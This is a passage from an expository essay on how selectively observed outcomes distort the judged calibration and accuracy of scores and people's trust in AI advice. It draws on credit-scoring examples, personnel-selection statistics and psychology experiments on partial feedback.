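How common this is depends on how often people override scores, and on what they know when they do. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who reject applicants with a county court judgment (an English court's order to pay a debt) even when the score, which doesn't use that information, favours them. They also point out that the extra information can come from an earlier scorecard rather than a person. A lender may have approved its old loans with a scorecard that used data which privacy rules now prohibit, so those approvals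 reflect information the new score can't use.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that much of the earlier work on selectively observed outcomes assumed that such hidden factors played no role. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who knows things that aren't in the recorded data, and in that case its method can only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded data, the judge's choices were unrelated to the outcome.

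### How the errors cancel

The three cases look alike from inside the lender's office, but they work differently. Somani and colleagues split the average error among selected cases into parts that make this visible. Measure error as the actual rate minus the score, so that a positive number means the score was too low. Then

error in the visible record = error over all cases + change from the mix of scores + change within scores.

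The "mix" term arises because approved cases fall into the score bands in different proportions from all cases. The "within" term arises because approved cases turn out better or worse than other cases with the same score. The "within" term is the covariance term from the background section, averaged over the approved cases.

| Case | All cases | Mix of scores | Within scores | Visible record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
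| Original score, approval by score | +14 | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Worthless score, approval by score | +14 | −23 | 0 | −9 |
| Band scored 0.85, approval by officer | −15 | 0 | +15 | 0 |

With the original score, the lender drops the two bands where the score was wrong, so the error doesn't show up in its record. With the officer, every band remains, but an equal and opposite selection effect hides the error in the band the lender is looking at.

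The worthless score has an average gap of 9 points in the visible record. That understates the problem, because the score was 16 points too high in one band and 4 points too low in the other, and these opposite errors partly offset each other in the average.

In Microsoft's advertising system, almost all of the effect came from within scores. That term was −7.5 points in one region and −7.0 in the other, and no other term exceeded one point in size. Somani and colleagues corrected for it by refitting the scores to the advertisements that survived filtering, which cut the ECE at that stage by 60% and 71%. Refitting would not help the lender with the officer, because its scores already fit the approved loans and it needs to know about the other 100 people.

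To find out how much private information this takes, they also simulated selection on two public datasets, keeping a tenth of the cases each time. In data from the advertising company Criteo, a selector that used the same inputs as the score moved the average error by 0.4 to 0.8 points. A selector that could use inputs withheld from the score moved it by 6.8 points in one direction or 7.7 in the other, depending on which cases it favoured. But in data on video recommendations, withheld inputs moved the error by less than a point. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how much the private information helps predict the outcome beyond what the score already predicts.

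### Einhorn and Hogarth on confidence and success

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked these questions about human judgment. Research had found the illusion of validity in both experts and laypeople, and they wanted to know why experience doesn't correct it.

As Einhorn and Hogarth summarised it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a manager who trusts a judgment about job applicants acts on it, and so typically never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. The manager sees only the hires, most of whom may do well for reasons that have little to do with the manager's judgment.

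The way people remember outcomes makes this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which subjects stored the information as frequencies, not probabilities. Turning a frequency into a probability takes extra work, because one must also keep track of the times the event did not happen. Einhorn and Hogarth connect this to a broader habit of not looking for evidence that could disprove a belief. Someone who remembers 444 good loans but doesn't ask "out of how many?" or "compared with what?" will find the worthless score from earlier quite convincing.

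They built a formal model of the process, in which confidence depends on how often good and bad outcomes occur and on how much weight each gets. The hit rate in turn depends on three things:

- the base rate;
- the selection ratio, meaning the share of all cases that get the action;
- the validity of the judgment, meaning its correlation with the outcome.

The action can also improve the outcome directly, as when a waiter gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. In the model, overconfidence in poor judgment could develop and persist under a wide range of conditions. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in people.

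### What a hit rate says about validity

Personnel psychologists had already worked out how the three quantities combine. Taylor and Russell published tables in 1939 that give the proportion of selected applicants who will succeed for a given base rate, selection ratio and validity. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* writes the relation as

hit rate = P(X ≥ x_c and Y ≥ y_c) / P(X ≥ x_c).

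X is an applicant's score and Y is their later performance. The two follow a bivariate normal distribution (each has a bell curve, and a straight line describes their relationship) with correlation r. The employer hires everyone whose score is at least x_c, and a hire counts as a success if their performance is at least y_c.

Usually this takes a computer or a table, but there is one case that can be done by hand. Suppose the employer hires half the applicants, and half of all applicants would succeed. Then both cutoffs are at the average, and

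hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This follows from splitting performance Y into a part that depends on the score X and an independent part Z, so that Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z. On a graph with X across and Z up, the cloud of applicants is equally dense in every direction from the centre, because X and Z are independent and have the same bell curve. The people who are both hired and successful fill a wedge with an angle of 90° + arcsin(r), and their share of all applicants is that angle divided by 360°. With r = 0.5, the arcsine is 30°, so the wedge is 120° wide and contains a third of all applicants. Half of all applicants are hired, so two thirds of the hires (67%) succeed.

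So a validity of 0.5, which would be respectable for a test of this kind, improves on a coin flip by only 17 percentage points, and a third of the people the employer rejected would have succeeded. At r = 0.2 the hit rate is 56%, and at r = 0.4 it is 63%.

Changing the other two quantities can do much more for the record than the score does:

| Base rate | Share selected | Hit rate if r = 0 | Hit rate if r = 0.5 |
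|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | A tenth | 50% | 84% |
| 80% | Half | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | A tenth | 80% | 97% |

A worthless score used on applicants with a base rate of 80% has a higher hit rate than a fairly good score used to select half of a group with a base rate of 50%. Anyone comparing two AI tools by their hit rates in different places, such as a lender's branches in a rich city and a poor city, could easily prefer the worse tool.

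Selecting fewer people also makes a score look better, provided it has some validity. The same score's hit rate rises from 67% to 84% when the employer hires a tenth of the applicants instead of half, but the employer then sees outcomes for only that tenth. The most selective users of a score therefore tend to have the highest hit rates and the least information about the people they didn't select.

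People who know their predictions have low validity may still make them too extreme. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board who predicted candidates' final grades in officer training. The officers knew of research that put the validity of their predictions at only about 0.20 to 0.40. Apart from predicting too few failures, they still spread their predicted grades as widely as the real ones, which would make sense only if they could predict almost perfectly.

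### Why selection can also make a score look worse

But the record can also understate how well a score ranks applicants, as the first lender's AUROC showed. This happens because approving only high scorers leaves a narrower range of scores in the data, which statisticians call range restriction.

In the running example, the 600 loans include 500 repaid and 100 in default, which makes 50,000 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer has the higher score in 21,600 pairs, and the two tie in 22,800. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 33,000 / 50,000 = 0.66. An auditor who saw only these loans would describe the score as perfectly calibrated but rather weak at ranking. Over all 1,000 applicants, the score is badly calibrated and its AUROC is slightly higher, at 0.70.

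AUROC fell less here than it did for the first lender, where it dropped from 0.77 to 0.66. Most of the low scorers here would have repaid, so leaving them out removed fewer correct rankings.

The effect can be severe when selection is strict. In the bivariate normal model with r = 0.5, the correlation is only about 0.33 among the top half of applicants and 0.23 among the top tenth. Over the same range, the hit rate climbs from 67% to 84% for a base rate of 50% (see the table of hit rates). So as an employer gets choosier, the same test looks better by its hit rate and worse by its correlation, though both figures are correct for the people hired. To avoid this difficulty, the National Academies Press's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* assumes a group who took the test and were then hired without regard to it, which shows the test's full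 potential effect.

Private information can inflate a visible AUROC, so not every visible AUROC should be adjusted upwards. Suppose two score bands of 100 applicants each both repay at 70%, so the score can't rank them. The upper band qualifies for larger loans, so officers interview those applicants and approve 50, who repay at 90%. The lender approves the whole lower band without interviews. The AUROC among approved applicants is 0.62, and all of that apparent skill comes from the officers' selection.

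Kozodoi and colleagues report that at Monedo, AUROC estimates based on accepted applicants typically differed from the value in the random sample by 0.12. The Brier score was off by 0.03, and the estimated share of bad loans by 3.6 percentage points. These are averages over repeated trials at one company that approved its loans automatically, so we can probably learn little from them about how officers' private information would affect such estimates.

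Selection can also distort comparisons between models, which is a problem for anyone choosing an AI by its record on past cases. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), on American consumer credit, cautions that differences in how well credit scores perform among approved applicants may not reflect the differences among all applicants. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained a set of credit models with different settings and ranked them by AUROC twice, once on accepted applicants and once on a sample that represented all applicants. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. The models were all variants of one method, so some may have been nearly as good as each other, and small differences in performance can easily change order. Even so, a lender that picked the top model on its accepted applicants would have done about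 as well choosing at random.

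## What people learn about a score from partial feedback

Most people who use a score never calculate its ECE. They form an impression of the score as outcomes come in, so what they learn depends on which outcomes they see. Psychologists have studied people who see every outcome, people who see none, and people who, like the lender, see outcomes only for the cases they choose.

### When people see every outcome

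People who find out after each case whether the AI was right can learn within minutes to correct for a badly calibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online for a task of 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move about for a second. They then saw which colour the AI thought had the most dots and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They got the answer straight away. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only way to beat chance was to learn what the confidence scores meant.

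The AI was right half the time for everyone, but each participant got one of four kinds of score, chosen at random:

| Scores | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
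| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a simple learning rule. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Then

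log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the participant's baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence, and w is how strongly v follows the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the scores at face value. After each round, the participant compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

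b becomes b + α × (g − v)

w becomes w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set the size of each step, and they can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. For example, someone in the overconfident group might start with b = 0.62 and w = 0.6, which is about average. When the AI reports 90% confidence, this person estimates an 87% chance that it is right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.22 and w to 0.50, using the group's estimated learning rates after an error (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person's estimate is 79%.

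People in the experiment learned most from surprises. When the AI was overconfident, their baseline trust moved faster after the AI was wrong than after it was right. When the AI was underconfident, their baseline trust moved faster after the AI was right, because the surprises were right answers given with low confidence. A lender that rejects applicants below a score threshold never sees whether they would have repaid, so it lacks the outcomes that people in the experiment used to correct for an underconfident score.

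The reversed scores were harder to learn. Of the participants who got them, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, these people ended with a w close to zero. They had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but hadn't worked out that high confidence was a bad sign.

The experiment was also easier than most real situations. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. Feedback was also immediate, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a loan is repaid.

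### When people see no outcomes

Without outcomes, the learning rule does nothing, because there is no g to compare with v. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in people. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

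On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
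|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Helpful | 95% | 90% |
| | Mixed | 80% | 88% |
| | Unhelpful | 61% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about, and right | Helpful | 67% | 38% |
| | Unhelpful | 21% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback relied about as much on an assistant that had been wrong all four times as on one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The first three rows come from two experiments run at different times, with 123 and 128 students, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results. The last two rows come from a third experiment, in which feedback was assigned at random, so it is stronger evidence that feedback made the difference.

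Even with feedback, the students' trust didn't distinguish well between the assistant's right and wrong answers. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong about the fifth question, and students had been 95% sure of their own correct answers on average. Two thirds of those who had seen it be right four times still gave up the correct answer in response to the assistant's. Its good record was evidence of its general accuracy, but students couldn't use that record to determine whether this particular answer was right.

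Students without feedback had some awareness of the assistant's mistakes. On a seven-point scale of how often it had been wrong, they gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. They also resisted some false claims on subjects they felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, students in the first two experiments adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. But this didn't carry over to the fifth question, where they knew less.

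When people get no feedback, they use an adviser's agreement with them as a substitute. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without being told the answers, because they put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making the assistant agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions and choosing questions so that each student was wrong about half of them.

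How much agreement can tell a user depends on how much the user knows. Suppose the user is right about a share u of yes-or-no questions and the AI about a share a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on a share

ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

of the questions. A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of questions, and with a 60% accurate AI on 56%. That is a difference the user could notice. But a user who is right half the time agrees with every AI on half the questions, however accurate it is. The students in these experiments averaged about 49%. Agreement is also misleading when the user and the AI make the same mistakes, for example because both believe a common myth.

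These results are a limited guide to ordinary use. The assistant was an older model instructed to persuade, and it gave its advice in conversation rather than as a confidence score. Also, few real assistants are wrong every time. The experiments suggest that using an AI for longer doesn't by itself teach people how far to trust it, although four questions give people little experience to learn from.

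### Three ways to treat an unseen outcome

The lender's position is between these extremes. The lender that approves on the score alone turned down 400 of its 1,000 applicants, and 240 of those 400 would have repaid. Its manager has seen 500 loans repaid and 100 default. The manager's beliefs now depend on how he or she thinks about the 400 rejected applicants.

The simplest approach is to ignore the rejected applicants and judge from the loans. People seem inclined to do something like this. In Enke's experiment, *What you see*, participants tended to neglect how the information on their screens had been selected. A manager who ignores the rejected applicants will think that 83% of all applicants would repay, because 500 of the 600 borrowers did.

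Alternatively, the manager may fill in the missing outcomes with the expected ones, remembering a rejected applicant as a bad risk. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) named this habit in the title of their paper, *Constructivist Coding*. They argue that people partly reconstruct their experience from what they know about the task, rather than just recording the outcomes they saw. A manager who does this with every rejection will believe that 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay.

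The manager might instead adjust for how the record came about, which requires a view about how rejected applicants differ from approved ones. Borrowers scored 0.90 repaid 90% of the time and those scored 0.70 repaid 70% of the time, so the manager might assume that the lower scores are accurate too. On that assumption, 80 of the applicants scored 0.40 and 20 of those scored 0.10 would have repaid, which brings the total number of good applicants to 600.

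The three approaches also produce different counts of the lender's right decisions. A decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or rejects someone who would default.

| What the manager does with the 400 | Believed base rate | Decisions believed right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 83% | 500 of 600 (83%) |
| Assumes every rejection was right | 50% | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Assumes the scores stay accurate below the threshold | 60% | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
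| Truth | 74% | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

Only 160 of the 400 rejections were correct, so the true number of correct decisions is 500 + 160 = 660. Approving everybody would have given 500 + 240 = 740 correct decisions.

Adjusting for selection gives the closest estimate of how many decisions were right, though it is still 14 points too high. Its estimate of the base rate is 14 points too low, a larger error than ignoring the rejections produces, because the score was accurate above the threshold and much too low below it. A manager who assumed nothing about the 400 rejections would say only that the base rate is between 50% and 90%, which is correct but uncomfortable to hold as an impression.

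Ignoring the rejections and assuming they were all correct lead to opposite mistakes about the base rate, but in this example both make the manager overconfident. In other cases, ignoring the rejections can make managers underestimate their own accuracy, which assuming that every rejection was correct can never do. At Monedo, the small-loan company, about 61% of ordinary loans stayed good, but an estimated 73–84% of rejections were correct. A manager who judged Monedo's screening by its loans alone would have underrated it, and one who assumed that every rejection was correct would not have been far wrong.

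When the manager fills in the missing outcomes, the largest error is in judging how well the score ranks people. If the manager counts all 400 rejected applicants as defaulters, they all have low scores and bad outcomes, so the score seems to rank people very well. The AUROC in this imagined record is 0.93, compared with 0.66 in the visible record and a true value of 0.70. Even the worthless score from the previous section, where every applicant has a 74% chance of repaying whatever their score, gets an imagined AUROC of 0.86. With that score, the manager would think that 844 of 1,000 decisions had been right, when the true number is 548.

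### Experiments where people see only the cases they choose

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, gives the design and main figures of the 2007 experiment by Elwin and colleagues. Sixty-four people looked at descriptions of companies, each with four numerical features such as the number of staff, and tried to pick the profitable ones. Profit depended on the four features, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 that participants had to work out. Half the companies were profitable.

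One group of 32 people practised on 120 companies and saw the result for every one. The other 32 practised on 240 companies but saw results only for those they picked, so someone who picked half would have seen as many results as a person in the first group. Everybody then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The people who had seen every result picked 52% of these companies, while those who had seen results only for their own picks picked 33%. A model in which people treat every rejection as correct predicted 34%.

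So people who had seen only their own picks became too choosy. This is evidence against the idea that they ignored the unseen companies when estimating how many were profitable. Most of their picks were presumably profitable, so ignoring the rest should have made them think profitable companies were common and pick more companies.

But there is another explanation for why they became choosy, which doesn't require them to imagine anything. Ghaffarzadegan's computer model shows how it could work. The simulated person gives each case a rating x and says yes if x reaches a threshold. After a decision that turns out to be wrong, the person moves the threshold part of the way towards that case:

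threshold becomes threshold + (x − threshold) / τ,

where a larger τ means slower learning. With full feedback, cases wrongly accepted push the threshold up and cases wrongly rejected push it down, and the threshold settles near its best value. When feedback comes only for accepted cases, and the person counts every rejection as right, nothing ever pushes the threshold down. It keeps rising as long as the person sees any mistakes at all. In the running example, the lender sees 100 defaults, each of which is a reason to be stricter, and hears nothing from the 240 good applicants it turned away.

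In this model, the threshold stays the same whether the person believes the rejections were right or has no opinion about them. We would therefore expect a low rate of picking companies from constructivist coding, but also from people who just react to the mistakes they see.

Ghaffarzadegan also ran thousands of simulations that varied the person's skill, speed of learning, and the share of rejections they counted as mistakes. In every simulation that came close to 33%, the person counted too few of their rejections as mistakes. But many combinations of these settings fitted, so the simulations can't be used to work out how many rejections real people thought were wrong. More skilled people had a smaller bias at the same level of confidence in their rejections. Slower learners did too, because one bad outcome moved their threshold less.

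Elwin's later solo experiments provide better evidence about beliefs. In *Living and Learning* (Elwin, 2013), participants decided which job applicants to hire and saw how suitable an applicant was only if they hired that person. The fewer applicants they hired, the smaller they thought the share of suitable applicants was. Assuming that rejected applicants were unsuitable would produce that belief, but reacting to visible mistakes wouldn't by itself. The thesis *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality* describes the same bias. People who remember their guesses about unseen cases as if they were real examples come to underestimate how common the cases they are looking for are.

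Elwin also found that wrong beliefs people held before the task could survive it. For example, a recruiter who believes that applicants from one college are better might hire mainly from there. Most of the hires do well, as most applicants from any college would have. The recruiter then has plenty of evidence that seems to support the belief, and very little about other applicants. Elwin's participants didn't adjust for how their sample was selected, even though they had selected it themselves.

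People's goals affected whether they corrected their wrong beliefs. In Elwin's study, people who were trying to learn hired more applicants than those told to perform well. They saw a more representative group, including the cases that could prove them wrong, and corrected their beliefs. Those told to perform well kept their wrong beliefs.

The harm from assuming that rejections are right should depend on the base rate. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) tested this in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*. They compared full feedback with partial feedback, given only after a yes, in tasks where 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were positive. At 50% and 80%, people with partial feedback said yes too rarely compared with people who got full feedback. At 20%, the two groups ended up saying yes about equally often, although people with partial feedback took longer to get there.

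The reason may be that assuming rejections are right is a reasonable shortcut when positive cases are rare, as with tumours, but a bad one when most cases would turn out well, as with the lender's applicants. If 200 of 1,000 cases are positive and somebody rejects 800, at most 200 of those rejections can be wrong, so at least three quarters are right. If 800 of the 1,000 are positive and somebody rejects 500, at least 300 of the rejections must be wrong.

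Stewart and colleagues regard their results as only partial support for constructivist coding. Their simulations suggest that people may only be overconfident about the decisions they get no feedback on, rather than treating every rejection as right. Someone who thinks nine out of ten rejections were correct, when only six were, would behave much like someone who thinks all ten were. Group averages can also hide differences between people, some of whom may fill in the missing outcomes while others allow for them.

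### Good decisions with wrong beliefs

Elwin and colleagues found in 2007 that learning from censored feedback did not impair people's decision-making performance, and Stewart and colleagues found only a small difference after 300 practice trials. At first sight, these results are hard to reconcile with a group that picked 33% of the companies when half were profitable.

The two findings are compatible because mistakes near the threshold do little harm. Suppose, as in Ghaffarzadegan's basic simulation, that half of all cases are positive and a person rates each case. The ratings for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. The person does best by accepting the half with the highest ratings. The table compares this with accepting only a third.

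| | Accepts half | Accepts a third |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are right | 69% | 67% |
| Hit rate | 69% | 76% |
| Decisions believed right, if every rejection counts as right | 85% | 92% |
| Believed base rate on the same assumption (truth: 50%) | 35% | 25% |

Being much too strict lowers this person's accuracy by only two percentage points. The cases that switch from accepted to rejected are borderline, and slightly more than half are positive, so rejecting them all is only slightly worse than accepting them all. The hit rate also rises, which feels like improvement. A person who assumes that every rejection was correct now believes that 92% of decisions are correct and only a quarter of cases are positive, and both beliefs are further from the truth than before.

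The lender's earnings show the same thing. It earned 350 from its loans, about 7% less than the 375 it could have earned at most with this score, by also lending to the applicants scored 0.40. Its manager, however, might think that 90% of its decisions were right when the true figure is 66%.

Wrong beliefs can do harm, though this lender lost little from them because the applicants it wrongly rejected would have been only slightly more profitable than break-even loans. If the 0.40 band would have repaid at 95% instead of 65%, rejecting it would have cost 175 rather than 25, and the manager would have seen nothing different. Beliefs about unseen cases also matter when somebody uses them for a new purpose. A manager who thinks half of all applicants are bad risks will see no point in a trial of lending to more of them, and one who thinks the score is right 90% of the time may decide to automate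 rejections in another branch.

Good performance on the cases people choose is therefore weak evidence that they understand the score. Wrong beliefs about the score also don't show that their decisions have been bad.

### Learning about an AI's score

In the experiments by Elwin and by Stewart and colleagues, participants made their own judgments without an AI. Li and Steyvers used AI confidence scores but gave feedback every time. We can combine these results to infer what people learn about an AI's score from censored feedback, but a few differences could affect that inference.

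The effect of assuming that rejections were right depends partly on who made them. The assumption makes the AI look good when the score alone decides, as it did for the manager with the worthless score, but it makes the AI look bad when a person overrides the AI. For example, the first lender's officers interviewed everybody scored 0.60 or above and declined 200 of them. An officer who thinks that all 200 would have defaulted will count each one as a mistake by the AI.

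| Score | Repayment rate among approved applicants | Officer's estimate for the whole band | True rate for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 35% | 50% |

The AI is overconfident here, but the officer thinks it is more overconfident than it is. A colleague who looks only at the loans will think it is perfectly calibrated, though both base their views on experience with the same applicants. Something similar probably happens with AI assistants. A user who discards an answer because it looks wrong, and never checks it, may remember it as another AI error that they caught.

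People may also be less willing to assume that an AI's rejections were correct than that their own were. Jones and colleagues found evidence against this, at least for advice in conversation. In their fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. It is unclear whether people would also trust an AI's rejections when nobody can check them.

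The learning rule of Li and Steyvers also predicts what a manager would learn when the score alone decides who gets a loan. Suppose the manager follows the rule and updates only when a loan produces an outcome. With the original score, borrowers repay at the rates the score predicts, so the manager should end up near b = 0 and w = 1, taking the scores at face value. Applying the same formula to applicants who were refused loans, the manager would estimate that 40% of those scored 0.40 would repay and 10% of those scored 0.10. The true rates are 65% and 55%. More loans would make the manager surer of b and w without correcting either repayment estimate.

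The rule does much better with the worthless score. Borrowers repay 74% of the time at both 0.90 and 0.70, so w should fall towards zero, and the manager should correctly conclude that every applicant, including those the lender rejected, has a 74% chance of repaying. The rule's success depends on whether the pattern above the threshold continues below it, which the manager can't see. It also depends on the manager tracking the two bands separately, because a manager who remembers only that most loans were repaid won't notice that w should be falling.

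The rule does not protect against an officer's private information. That information can make all the outcomes the manager sees consistent with a score that is too high, as in the band scored 0.85.

To find out what a lending team has learned from a score, one can ask its members how many of the last 100 applicants they rejected would have repaid. People who say "hardly any" are probably filling in the outcomes they expected, and those who give the same rate as for approved applicants may be ignoring how the lender decided whom to approve. People who give a number in between have some theory about the rejected applicants, and one can then ask where it came from. "I don't know" most accurately describes what the visible record has taught them.

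## How trust and distrust shape the evidence that follows

In the examples so far, the rule for choosing cases stayed the same while the outcomes came in. In practice, people change how they use an AI as they learn about it. Their trust in a score affects which cases they act on, they see outcomes only for those cases, and those outcomes change their trust. An early impression can therefore limit the evidence that might have corrected it.

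Experiments on trust in AI often break this loop. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, users learn after every case whether they and the AI were right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. Their trust affects whether they take the AI's advice but not which outcomes they see.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, an asymmetry in how experience corrects mistakes. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and find out that it is worse than they thought, but people who underrate it stop choosing it and so never find out that it is better. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. The paper offers the effect as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which others had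 attributed to character or culture.

People can underrate an option even if they never give it up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that trying an option less often after a bad impression is enough to cause this. In his example, an option's payoffs vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The learner's estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs.

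Across many learners, the mean estimate is −0.141, although the true value is 0. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the estimates fall below 0 (an exact calculation gives 58.5%).

The reason is that a bad start keeps more of its weight, because fewer later payoffs dilute it. Suppose the first two payoffs average +1, so their sum is 2. The learner then takes ten more, which add nothing on average, so the expected estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. The average of the first two payoffs is, on average, 0.564 away from 0. A good start therefore leads to an average estimate of 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094, and a bad start to −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the overall expected estimate is the midpoint, −0.141.

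With k payoffs at the start, h more after a good start, l more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of σ, the general formula is

mean error = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

The error grows with σ, so people will tend to underrate an erratic AI more than a steady one that is equally good on average. It shrinks as the numbers of payoffs grow, and it disappears if h and l are equal. If l is larger than h, the error changes sign, so a bank that tests an AI more thoroughly after a bad start than after a good one will tend to overrate it.

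A company can avoid this error by pooling people's outcomes instead of averaging their opinions. In Denrell's example, the average of the learners' estimates is too low because an estimate based on three payoffs counts as much as one based on twelve. Adding up all the payoffs and dividing by their total number gives an answer that tends towards the true value of 0. This works only if people see an outcome every time they try the AI.

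### Why careful learners can still end up with low opinions

A better learner would allow for small samples, as a Bayesian learner does. It starts with a belief about how good such tools are in general (the prior) and updates it with each observation, so a few observations change it less than many. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are right on average, whatever rule they use to decide how much to sample. If they could predict that more evidence would lower their estimate, they should have lowered it already.

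Yet most of these learners end up with a belief below the prior average. Suppose tools vary in quality around an average of 0, and the learners follow the same rule of ten more or one more. When single payoffs vary as much as the tools do, 53.4% of the learners end up with a belief below 0. When payoffs are much noisier, 57.7% do.

These results are compatible because the low beliefs are less extreme. They are based on three payoffs, so the learner keeps them close to the prior, while the high beliefs are based on twelve and can move further away. If 57.7% of beliefs are below 0 and the average is exactly 0, the beliefs above 0 must be on average 1.36 times as far from 0 as those below it.

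"Below 0" means below the average of all tools. Each learner is as likely to overrate their tool as to underrate it. But among learners whose tool is exactly average, 58.5% underrate it, the same share as with plain averages, because allowing for small samples moves a negative estimate closer to 0 without making it positive. The overall average comes out right because learners whose tools really are bad also test them very little, and so rate them less harshly than the tools deserve.

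### Misplaced cynicism

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested a similar idea about trust between people. We find out when we trust someone who lets us down, but usually not when we refuse to trust someone who would have been honest.

Dean reports in *The Trust Gap* that 120 participants watched short videos of 56 people and decided, for each person, whether to hand over €7.50 in the hope of getting back half of a €30 pot. They estimated that 52% of the people would share the money, but 80% did. Participants who learned how everyone had behaved, including people they hadn't trusted, raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. Those who learned only about the people they had trusted remained more cynical, as did those who got no feedback.

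The participants seem to have brought their cynicism with them, so partial feedback didn't have to create it. But we still need to explain why the feedback didn't correct it. Someone who trusts half the people in the videos, and picks them no better than chance, will see about 22 out of 28 share the money. That should cast doubt on an estimate of 52%. Perhaps the participants assumed that the people they hadn't trusted would have cheated, as constructivist coding would predict, or perhaps they thought the people they had trusted were exceptions.

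In *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues discuss another explanation, that people underestimate others' trustworthiness to avoid serious mistakes. That might explain why the estimates start low. But participants still underestimated others when they were paid for accuracy, so they probably weren't just giving cautious answers, and full feedback corrected much of the error.

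People also trust strangers more than their beliefs justify. In two studies described in *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer), participants put the chance of getting their money back at 45% and 59% on average. Given the odds they said they would accept in a lottery, only 30% should have handed the money over, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against questioning a stranger's integrity. The norm also gives cynical people extra chances to discover that they are wrong. People who distrust an AI may not get those extra chances, since they don't worry about insulting it.

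But people may start with a better opinion of an AI than of a stranger. Jones and colleagues conclude that people highly trust language models even if they have never used one. So we also need to know what happens when trust starts too high.

### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

Someone who distrusts a hot stove after being burned stops touching it, and so gets no more evidence about it. But a doctor who distrusts an AI still orders biopsies, and can compare the results with the AI's predictions. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, worked out what such a doctor would learn in the long run.

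In their model, each patient has the disease with probability p, the base rate (doctors call it the prevalence). The doctor either suspects disease or doesn't, and the AI either flags the patient or doesn't. The AI is either better or worse than the doctor, and b is the doctor's current belief that it is better. For each patient:

1. The doctor combines both signals, using b to decide how much weight the AI deserves, and works out the probability of disease.
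2. If that probability is at least r, the doctor orders a biopsy.
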